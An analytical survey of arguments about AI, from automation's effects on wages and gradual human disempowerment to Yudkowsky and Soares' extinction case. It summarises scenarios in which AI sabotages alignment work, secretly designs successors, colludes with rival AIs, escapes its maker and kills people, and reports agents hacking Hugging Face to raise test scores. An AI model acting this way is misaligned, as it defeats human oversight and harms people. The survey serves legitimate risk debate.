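Bostrom's proposal for reliably keeping population from outgrowing resources is a singleton, a single decision-making order at the highest level in the world that is strong enough to prevent unwanted competition. It could be a democratic world government, an AI or a set of rules that everyone had the means to enforce. It would not have to manage daily life. Bostrom suggests that it could tax minds that did nothing but compete, and could support minds that led enjoyable lives so that they did not die out. Alexander hopes for something similar, a "Gardener" that protects human values from competition.

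A singleton would need to act before settlers left for other stars, or make sure they took its rules with them, because orders would take years to reach them. Competition destroys some good things, but it also removes bad governments, so a singleton with bad values and no rivals might last forever. Hanson agrees that strong central control could prevent a return to subsistence, though he doesn't expect it by default.

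Governments could limit copying without controlling everything else, for example by licensing each copy or requiring anyone who makes one to give it enough capital to live on. In 1994 Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, because total wealth would still grow and the proceeds could compensate people who lost their wages. He admitted in a footnote that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also argued against delaying copying, because the cheaper it is when it begins, the more easily the first few dozen emulations could fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance.

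### Living on property

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages fall below subsistence, because people also earn income from investments. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their argument holds for landowners, but not for people who own nothing.

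The ecologist Salvador Pueyo, in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), doubts that people could live on a tiny share of an enormous economy. If most growth took place in computing while food stayed limited, machines could bid up the price of farmland until people with small incomes could not afford to eat. Pueyo also thinks owners might lose their income. Firms that paid no dividends could reinvest everything and outgrow those that did, until almost no profit reached people. This assumes a government too weak to make firms pay their shareholders or their taxes, which is the case he set out to examine.

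People would also have to keep their property. Hanson argues that ems would respect human property because they would rely on the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. He also argued in 1994 that short people don't rise up and kill the tall, partly because nobody knows which group would be next. But ems would go through about a thousand years of politics during one year of a human's retirement, and very few estates in human history have lasted a thousand years. Barnett is optimistic on the whole but does not rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

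### Work that people might keep

Some jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them, as Bostrom suggested of priests and politicians. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, names the "relational sector", roughly the work whose value depends on who does it, as one candidate for lasting scarcity. Korinek says that parents may want a human carer for their children, football fans want to watch people, the law requires judges to be human, and somebody has to say whether an AI's conduct matches human values. He expects most of these jobs to dwindle as people grow used to machines.

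Demand for human-made services comes from people, so it lasts only while they have money to spend. If two people without land or savings sell each other therapy, the trade gives them no additional money for food. Such services can spread wealth among people, but they can't replace income from outside the group.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. He calls work a bottleneck if growth can't continue without more of it, as with energy, logistics and science. Other work, such as hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics, is supplementary. In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

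A worker's wage can then be no higher than the value of the computing power that would replace her. If copying an hour of her work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $30 of goods, nobody will pay her more than $30 for that hour. Her wage stays about the same while the economy grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world could eventually perform 10^54 calculations a second. Eight billion human brains, each performing 10^18 calculations a second, would together perform about 10^28, so human work would earn less than one part in 10^26 of total income.

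Yet total wages in this model never fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo imagines moving a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce as much as they used to. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output, which is impossible because the economy already uses everyone efficiently. They must therefore earn at least as much as they did before AGI.

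Restrepo acknowledges that this reasoning fails if production also needs something else that is limited, because the zone would have to compete for it. This is the main difference between his model and Barnett's, in which land is fixed. He adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

In the valley, whether we gain from the copies depends on whether we own land. Before the copies arrive, four workers on one field grow eight tonnes and pay four in rent. Afterwards, the rent for a field is 40 tonnes. Four people who own their field can lease it to the copies and live on ten tonnes each, but four tenants can't cover the rent even with their whole harvest.

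## Losing influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in each, without a seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if every AI did what its users asked. A family that owns a field can live on the rent only while courts and police uphold its claim to the land. Governments have protected people's property and rights for moral reasons, but also because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

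The argument that people could lose influence without an AI takeover has four premises. Institutions serve people partly because they need human labour, attention and consent. AI will remove much of that need. Competition will favour the companies and governments that replace people soonest. People who lose influence in one area will be less able to defend it in others. If all four premises are true, people could end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

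The least familiar premise is that people influence institutions by being needed. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a shop. They also do so without trying, because a factory stops if its workers starve and a police force stops if its officers stay at home. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this unplanned influence because they have never lived without it.

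People can sometimes regain influence they have lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. If a country let AI run its tax office, its people would not meet this definition as long as voters could still make the office hire people again.

### The economy

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of its output goes to pay workers. Most production is therefore by people and for people. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a woman with coffee because she has money, and she has money because somebody pays for her work. If AI did the work, wages would no longer give people this power to direct what the economy produces.

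People might lose economic influence while growing richer. Suppose the economy grows 100-fold and consumers spend twice as much. Their share of spending falls from 70% to 1.4%, and most firms then do better by serving other customers, such as companies that build computers for AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI outbids people for land and energy, or if firms stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive.

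Several incentives push firms to hand work and decisions to AI. A company whose managers check every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but few such taxes or rules apply to AI. Expecting automation can also hasten it. If students avoid a profession because they think AI will take it over, and firms stop training beginners, the resulting shortage of skilled people soon gives employers another reason to use AI.

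The premise about competition is convincing for firms, since a firm that can't compete may go bankrupt and then employ nobody. It is less convincing for the economy as a whole, because a company run by AI still has shareholders, who can spend its profits as they like. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could do business too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise, and that some AI systems may in effect own themselves. Governments could prevent AI from owning property for as long as they wanted, so this part of the argument depends heavily on what happens to the state.

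### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and stories as competing to spread. Harmful ideas can spread too, but until now only human communities have passed them on, and an idea that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. The Shakers, for example, an American sect that gave up sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

AI could weaken this limit by writing, recommending and even consuming culture itself. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so it entered the text that companies used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from another company, Meta. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge,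 and AI companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour, so the episode is also evidence that people can still correct a cultural product they dislike.

AI might also invent and test persuasive material faster than people could learn to resist it. People took years to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and may take longer to become wary of an AI companion that offers unlimited patience and affection. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the researcher Tianyi Alex Qiu described evidence at Duvenaud's July 2025 workshop that AI's output influences what people write and say, in a loop that could entrench particular values.

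People could lose control of human culture even if it does not decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools help Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach larger audiences, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

This is the hardest part of the argument to test, because culture shapes what people want. If our grandchildren prefer AI friends to human ones, we may think they have lost something while they think they have chosen well.

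### The state

The historian Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive because they depended on their people for taxes and soldiers. Governments that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and those that needed a willing army had a reason to extend political rights. Even dictators need human guards, who may refuse an order. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup collapsed within three days.

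AI could replace taxpaying workers, police and much of the army. Better surveillance could also let a government break up protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. An oversight board might need another AI to check the answers.

Engineers could build military AI that refused illegal orders more reliably than a frightened conscript does, so automating an army would not necessarily make it more obedient to a tyrant. But the government would have to want this safeguard, and outsiders would have to be able to check that it worked.

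Competition between countries could make such restraint harder. At the same workshop, Morgan MacInnes presented joint work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological rivalry can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied, using game theory, that citizens' welfare can survive under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. Today's rivalry between America and China is close to that condition, though this would matter less if many countries could build equally good AI.

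Using one institution to repair another can create a new weakness. A dividend, for instance, would restore some of the purchasing power people lost with their wages. It would also make them dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes, and give that government a new way to punish them. Regulating AI-made culture could protect people from manipulation but could also give officials more control over speech. Companies already use money to gain political influence, as tobacco firms did for decades, and can use that influence to make more money.

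None of this proves that a dividend or regulation would fail. Institutions also correct each other, as when courts and health campaigns eventually curbed the tobacco firms. But those campaigns relied on voters, journalists and judges whom the tobacco industry could not replace.

### The intelligence curse

A closely related argument began with Rudolf Laine's essay *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*, published on 28 December 2024. Laine pointed out that money often fails to buy talent. In 1903 Samuel Langley had government money to build an aeroplane, but two bicycle makers, the Wright brothers, succeeded first. If money could buy unlimited copies of the best engineer, outsiders would lose one of their main ways of defeating the powerful. States would also have less reason to care about their people. Laine thought even a good outcome might resemble a much richer but more unequal Norway, in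 which almost nobody could rise by their own efforts.

Luke Drago gave the problem its name in *The Intelligence Curse* and compared it with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. In 2025 he and Laine developed the argument in an essay series of the same name. They argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can help or threaten those in power. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

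This affects even jobs that people would rather give to a human. Most parents may want human teachers, but a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect people to remain in control of the most powerful institutions, at least for a while. They worry mainly about what the few people in control would do to everyone else.

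One proposed way to track people's loss of influence is to watch where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A government that came to rely on a few AI companies as Saudi Arabia relies on oil might begin to treat its citizens as an expense.

Oil states have varied widely in how they treat their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. Equatorial Guinea still had 109 infant deaths per thousand in 2010, and most of its people remained desperately poor. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their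 citizens, is therefore wrong to include Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that the threat of revolt would help people after AGI. A ruler who spends money on people out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless.

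Their example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker. They contrast its extreme poverty with minerals worth more than $24 trillion, but those minerals are still in the ground and earn nothing. Congo has also suffered a brutal colonial history and repeated wars. Even the general link between oil and dictatorship is disputed. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no sign that relying on resources made them more authoritarian.

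Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth about $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and ordinary Norwegians have benefited greatly. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but strong democracies did not.

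Norway's experience suggests that good institutions can withstand great wealth if they exist before the wealth arrives, but it doesn't show that they would survive if nobody needed the population. Oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and most Norwegian adults have jobs, so a government that ruined its schools or imprisoned its engineers would still do itself serious harm.

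Military service provides a closer test of whether rights outlast the need for people. Mass armies helped to win ordinary men the vote in several countries. The United States ended the draft in 1973 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011, yet neither country took the vote away from those who no longer had to fight. Most pensioners have stopped working, but they also keep their rights and often use them to protect their pensions. Habit, law and moral belief therefore help to preserve people's rights even when their service or work is no longer needed.

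But former conscripts still pay taxes, and pensioners have the support of workers who expect to retire one day, so each group has allies whom the state needs. Full automation could leave everyone without such allies. Kuwait shows how exposed people can be when the state barely needs their taxes. Its elected parliament had real powers, but oil paid for most of the government. When the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution in May 2024, citizens could not threaten to withhold taxes because they paid almost none.

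### When selection favours helpful AI

Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that machines might succeed us, also thought they would probably treat us kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a mathematical model of when such dependence would protect people. Their results, dated 18 November 2026, follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

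Lo and Zhao imagine lineages of AI systems, such as model families, that grow or shrink with each cycle of training and deployment. They call a system aligned if it uses a share of its resources to help people, whatever its goals. A self-directed system uses all its resources to copy itself, so in normal times self-directed systems multiply faster.

Systems in one lineage share code and data centres, so a single fault can disable them all. This happens in each cycle with probability p. People then decide which systems to restore, and if they choose those that have been helpful, a lineage with some helpful systems recovers while a purely selfish one may disappear. Helping people slows a lineage's growth when there is no fault but prevents it from being wiped out when there is one. Over many cycles, a lineage with some helpful systems can therefore outgrow a purely selfish one, even if no AI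 understands or intends this.

The share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1−p)(1−s+h)/(2s−1),

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it exceeds one. Here s measures how accurately people direct their help. They restore an aligned system with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1−s. The ability of AI to restore itself, compared with people's ability to restore it, is h.

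Suppose failures strike in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10% of a system's resources. If people judge perfectly and AI can't restore itself, the favoured share is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. The share falls to about 15% if people judge correctly 95% of the time, and to zero if their accuracy is below roughly 85.5%. Even with perfect human judgement, it is zero once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

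AI could cross that threshold without any new technology. If people can repair only a fixed number of systems, each system becomes less likely to get useful help as the AI population grows. In the example, AI that began with a twentieth of people's repair capacity would cross the threshold after its population roughly quadrupled. A lineage could also build its own backups, and once these protected it using fewer resources than helping people did, selection would abruptly stop favouring alignment.

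People may also become less vigilant. Checking whether an AI is really helpful takes effort, but it benefits everyone, including people who never check. Lo and Zhao treat careful checking as a trait that passes from one human generation to the next. In their model, checking dies out if its benefits are shared equally, because people who don't check do better. It can survive if those who check keep some of the benefits for themselves, but generally only if enough people already do it. In a separate calculation, as AI becomes more reliable, people keep fewer skills that work without it, which leaves them less able to control it.

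Partial alignment may not be enough for people to survive. If each self-directed system does as much harm as an aligned system does good, at least half of AI behaviour has to be aligned once AI vastly outnumbers people and its effects grow without limit. In the example, selection aligns at most 20%, so the human population shrinks towards zero if AI can also outgrow it without human help. If AI can't repair itself at all, the model rules out this outcome, because a shrinking human population repairs fewer systems and the AI population shrinks too.

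Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of parameter values, assuming that AI could not repair itself, and found enough alignment for people in only 2.4% of them. Nobody knows the true values, or even how often such failures occur, so this figure is not an estimate of the chance of survival. The model also assumes that self-directed AI harms people. Selection can also be slow, taking 12 to 45 human generations in three of their examples. Companies would redesign their systems many times in that period, so their choices may matter much more than this kind of selection.

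Rewarding helpful systems in normal times changes the results considerably. Selection favours complete alignment if the reward, as a share of a system's ordinary resources, is at least c/(2s−1). With a cost (c) of 10% and an accuracy (s) of 95%, a reward of about 11% is enough. This is the most encouraging result in the model because customers already pay for AI they find useful, though they may mistake being pleased for being helped.

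Punishment is less reliable. In one example, where people misjudge a tenth of systems, genuinely compliant systems outcompete the others only if the penalty cuts a misbehaving system's growth by between about 12% and 56%. A smaller penalty makes selfishness worthwhile, while a larger one favours AI that only looks aligned, because honest systems are sometimes penalised by mistake. When control ends, any alignment that depended on it begins to erode.

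### Public resistance

People in these accounts lose influence without much resistance. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds this unrealistic. In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but neglect feedback that could stop it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and their opponents organise too.

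England's Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Recent resistance to AI includes hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the 2023 strike in which Hollywood writers demanded limits on its use. Jedlička expects more resistance, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals who may be good at organising. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost work or freedom because of it.

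He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protection for workers, while China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. If people in one country lost influence, other countries might take warning. Fear of advanced AI could also change how the technology develops before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

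The Hollywood writers' strike is some evidence for his view and against the idea that workers are passive. After nearly five months, the writers won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI.

The strike is weaker evidence about what would happen later, because the studios still needed the writers' scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. People also give up influence in ways that no contract covers, for example when a manager stops reading the reports that an AI writes for her, or when a striking writer lets a chatbot choose his pension fund.

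Machine-breaking has a mixed record too. Parliament made breaking textile frames punishable by death in 1812, and soldiers helped suppress the Luddites. The Swing Riots did not stop mechanisation either, but they may have helped win political reform. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that English constituencies close to the riots elected more supporters of reform in 1831. The Great Reform Act, which extended the vote, followed a year later.

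Kulveit and colleagues' answer to Jedlička is that automated security forces could make revolt futile. Jedlička considers their treatment of conflict too brief, but he concedes that today's protests are too small to halt AI and that failed uprisings can strengthen those in power. He also accepts that disempowerment could proceed quietly for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His critique is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. The outcome of a conflict would depend largely on whether governments still needed people's work and obedience when it came.

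### Whether aligned advisers would prevent the drift

Suppose everyone had an AI adviser that was completely loyal to them and as capable as those working for governments and large companies. If people gradually lose power because they don't notice it happening or can't organise, such advisers might solve both problems. An adviser could read a thousand-page bill overnight and warn a nurse that page 640 would make it harder to remove the government. One of the remedies in *The Intelligence Curse* is similar, AI that developers align directly to individual users.

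AI advisers could also bargain with each other on behalf of millions of people, at almost no cost. Aviv Ovadya proposed such AI delegates at Duvenaud's workshop as a way to strengthen democracy. Shareholders and ministers would have advisers too, and few of them want to lose control to machines. The best argument for optimism is that people should be able to prevent a disaster that nearly all of them foresee and hardly any of them want.

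People can foresee a bad outcome and still be unable to prevent it. In Alexander's example of the polluted lake, a loyal adviser would tell each fish farmer to switch off his filter unless an agreement bound the others. The adviser could draft that agreement, but somebody would have to enforce it. Good advice also can't replace bargaining power. If nobody needs a worker's labour, a strike will achieve nothing, however well her adviser plans it.

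Relying on AI advisers could shift decisions away from people. *Who's in Charge* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. These teams could displace people who work without AI if they are more productive, even if their work reflects human values less well. A minister who always followed her AI adviser would still hold office but would decide little. She could ask a different AI to check the advice, but she might be no better at judging the second opinion than the first.

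A person's wishes might also change after twenty years among AI companions. An AI adviser that faithfully served her new wishes might help her give up influence she would once have fought to keep. That may be a free choice, and an adviser that overruled it would be taking control for itself.

AI advisers would help most while people still had votes, property and work that others needed. They could help people use that leverage to secure rights that would be hard to reverse, such as shares in AI companies or a veto over the automation of the army. If the advisers arrived after people had lost that leverage, they could explain what had happened but might be unable to change it. Their usefulness would also depend on who built them. An adviser would not be loyal to its user if it never recommended a competitor's product or a law that would cost its maker money.

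## The argument that superintelligence would end humanity

People could lose their influence gradually even if every AI did what its users asked. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) instead expect a superintelligence that obeys nobody and kills everyone on Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and Nate Soares is its president. Critics use "doomer", an often hostile label, for anyone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity.

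Their argument has four premises. Companies will build superintelligence unless governments stop them. Training won't give it the goals its makers intend. Whatever goals it has instead, it could pursue them better without people. If people resisted, they would lose.

Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would put the chance of extinction at about 41%. That is frightening, but far from the certainty in the book's title. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar complaint when he accused doomers of adding "one dubious assumption after another", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023).

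### Whether companies will build it

The book's title begins with "if" because Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban work on superintelligence. Companies are trying to build it. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Pinker thinks the idea of superintelligence is confused. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, but he set out his case in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He argued that people who predict AI will end humanity treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through clever people to a machine that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can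 learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that his argument requires only that this progress continue until the models overtake people. He cited Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He also recalled a 2017 spoof paper that "proved" no machine could be larger than a person, even though cruise ships are, because objects can be big in some ways and small in others.

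Alexander then reviewed Pinker's earlier claims. In 2022, when models could not reliably add one trophy to two others on a table, Pinker guessed that larger versions would keep making such mistakes. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". He now admits that he underestimated language models, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. Pinker's point about experiments still matters for the speed of progress, since even a superintelligence would have to wait for results, but it is no reason to expect progress to stop at the human level.

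### Whether training can give AI the right goals

Engineers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than by writing in its goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different goals could produce the same scores. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. An AI that learned to please its users might likewise want something that coincided with pleasing them only during training. In his Astral Codex Ten review of their book, Alexander describes developers as adding "superficial tendencies towards compliance" and trusting that AI is too dumb for mistakes to matter much.

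Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, complain in *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. Its comparison with evolution is loose, because AI developers can to some extent test their systems in thousands of artificial situations, examine the systems' thoughts and plan corrections to the next generation, none of which was possible in human evolution. An AI's goals might also be slightly wrong without being deadly, as most people's are.

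Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers do all this testing while the AI is too weak to defeat anyone. The first AI that could take over would be in a new situation, and people would not get a second try if it behaved differently there.

Events in 2026 offer some support to both sides. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to raise their test scores were pursuing what training had rewarded, even though their makers did not want this. But people discovered the attack and could learn from it, which is how developers hope to fix such problems.

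The argument would be much weaker if capable models repeatedly passed up real chances to gain power while believing that nobody was watching. This is hard to test, because a model that guesses it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. The charge that nothing could refute the argument is therefore only partly fair.

### Whether AI would want people out of the way

Very different goals require some of the same steps. An AI that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to build ships would both benefit from more electricity, more computers and protection from being switched off. This idea, called instrumental convergence, implies that a superintelligence would gather resources and remove obstacles regardless of its goal. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* notes that people could be both resources and obstacles.

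Pinker replies that doomers confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He still calls most of their scenarios preposterous, including the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. Readers commenting on the 2022 exchange *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* thought he had missed the point, because under instrumental convergence an AI can seek power without valuing it for its own sake. The Hugging Face attack supports their objection, since the agents broke into another organisation's systems only to improve a score.

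A better objection is that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing people. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI could leave the planet alone and still capture all the rest. Even a slight concern for people might be enough to save them.

Yudkowsky answered this in 2024 with the example of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth about $170 billion. Giving a stranger $77 would use up the same tiny share of his wealth, but strangers can't expect him to do it. But some rich people do give to strangers, because they care a little about them. The case for extinction therefore depends on an AI that has no such concern, or that could satisfy it in some other way, such as by keeping a few people in a zoo. An AI might also kill people early, while they could still build a rival to it, even if sparing them later would take few of its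 resources.

### Whether people would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to beat humanity as easily as a chess program beats a grandmaster. Anyone can predict that the program will win, even without being able to predict its moves. They likewise don't claim to know what a real superintelligence would do, but their book includes an extinction story in which an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and eventually engineers a plague.

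The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that many real tasks resemble chess. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. People already control the armies, factories and power stations, and an AI would gain that control only if people handed it over or failed to guard it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their staff. As AI spreads, people could audit AI systems, restrict their permissions and install automatic cut-offs.

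Evidence from 2026 counts against part of this view. AI now far outperforms people at mathematics, as it already did at chess, and Anthropic handed most of its coding to AI within about two years. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about the rest of the economy, where hospitals and courts change much more slowly than software companies. They also offer "normal technology" partly as advice about how to treat AI. The Hugging Face attack shows that the restrictions they recommend can fail, which is a reason both to doubt their reassurance and to build better restrictions.

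Much also depends on what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The reviewer in Lawfare lists this among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle. A smaller disaster might frighten governments into acting in time. Weaker AI might also help people defend themselves, if they could trust it.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025) describes how all four premises could come true within a few years. By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-4. About 300,000 copies of it run at fifty times human thinking speed, so each does about a year's thinking every week. Training rewarded Agent-4 for completing tasks and seeming honest, so it cares about research and treats honesty as an annoying constraint. An older model catches Agent-4 apparently sabotaging alignment work, and a whistleblower tells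 the newspapers. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials and manages the economy so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. By the end of 2028 new factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, use a peace treaty as cover to replace themselves with a single successor. People enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income until mid-2030, when the AI decides they are in its way. It kills most of them with biological weapons and the rest with drones, and keeps scans of their brains.

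In the slowdown ending, two committee members vote differently and the 6–4 decision goes the other way. Engineers stop the copies of Agent-4 from sharing thoughts, question them separately and catch them in contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down and build models that reason in readable English, so they can see what is wrong with each version's goals and correct the next. The American government also shuts down rival projects and has them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

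In this future, superintelligence arrives in April 2028. It makes a deal with China's misaligned AI, giving it a share of the resources in space, and poverty disappears. People survive and live well, but a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president, controls the superintelligence. The committee keeps the 2028 election fair, partly from idealism and partly because somebody might expose them if they didn't. Ordinary people have superintelligent advisers on their phones that answer honestly "except on certain topics". Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend this future, and they think it quite plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4.

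In November 2026, Pinker remarked in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that 2027 was about six weeks away. However, 2027 was the group's most likely year for AGI, and the killing in the story happens in 2030. The group has since moved its forecasts years later and then earlier again, and it remains very uncertain. In January 2026, the middle 80% of Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

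In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They estimated that if that pace continued, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The predictions for 2026 have done better. In the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic research by 50% early in the year and roughly doubles its pace by the end. Cotra estimates a speedup of two to three times at Anthropic. One of the graders wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was also ahead of the scenario. Public alarm also came earlier than the scenario predicted. Its fictional whistleblower appears in October 2027, but Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes how Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, caused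 a national uproar in September 2026 by leaving Anthropic and warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

The scenario was less accurate about the industry. It gives one American company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but several companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026. The AI Futures Project therefore published a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two strong rivals are only a month behind the leader.

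### What experts' probabilities mean

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for most versions of the question and 10% for one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 round gave a probability of at least 10%. Averages are higher, at 15–20% according to Noahpinion, because some researchers give very large figures.

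Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions were written from a doomer's perspective. Only one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited answered, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

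A survey by University College London asked AI researchers to say in their own words what worried them. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that only 3% raised existential risk, and that researchers were more likely to mention misinformation, job losses and surveillance. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity may still name job losses first because they are much more likely.

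Fifty-nine people who attended a 2026 summit on existential security put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and an average of 34%. Most of them work on preventing such disasters, and people who thought the risk negligible would have had little reason to attend.

Prominent people's estimates are even harder to compare. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, gives a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Amodei's 10–25% is for AI going "catastrophically wrong", which might leave many survivors. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks an asteroid is a greater danger.

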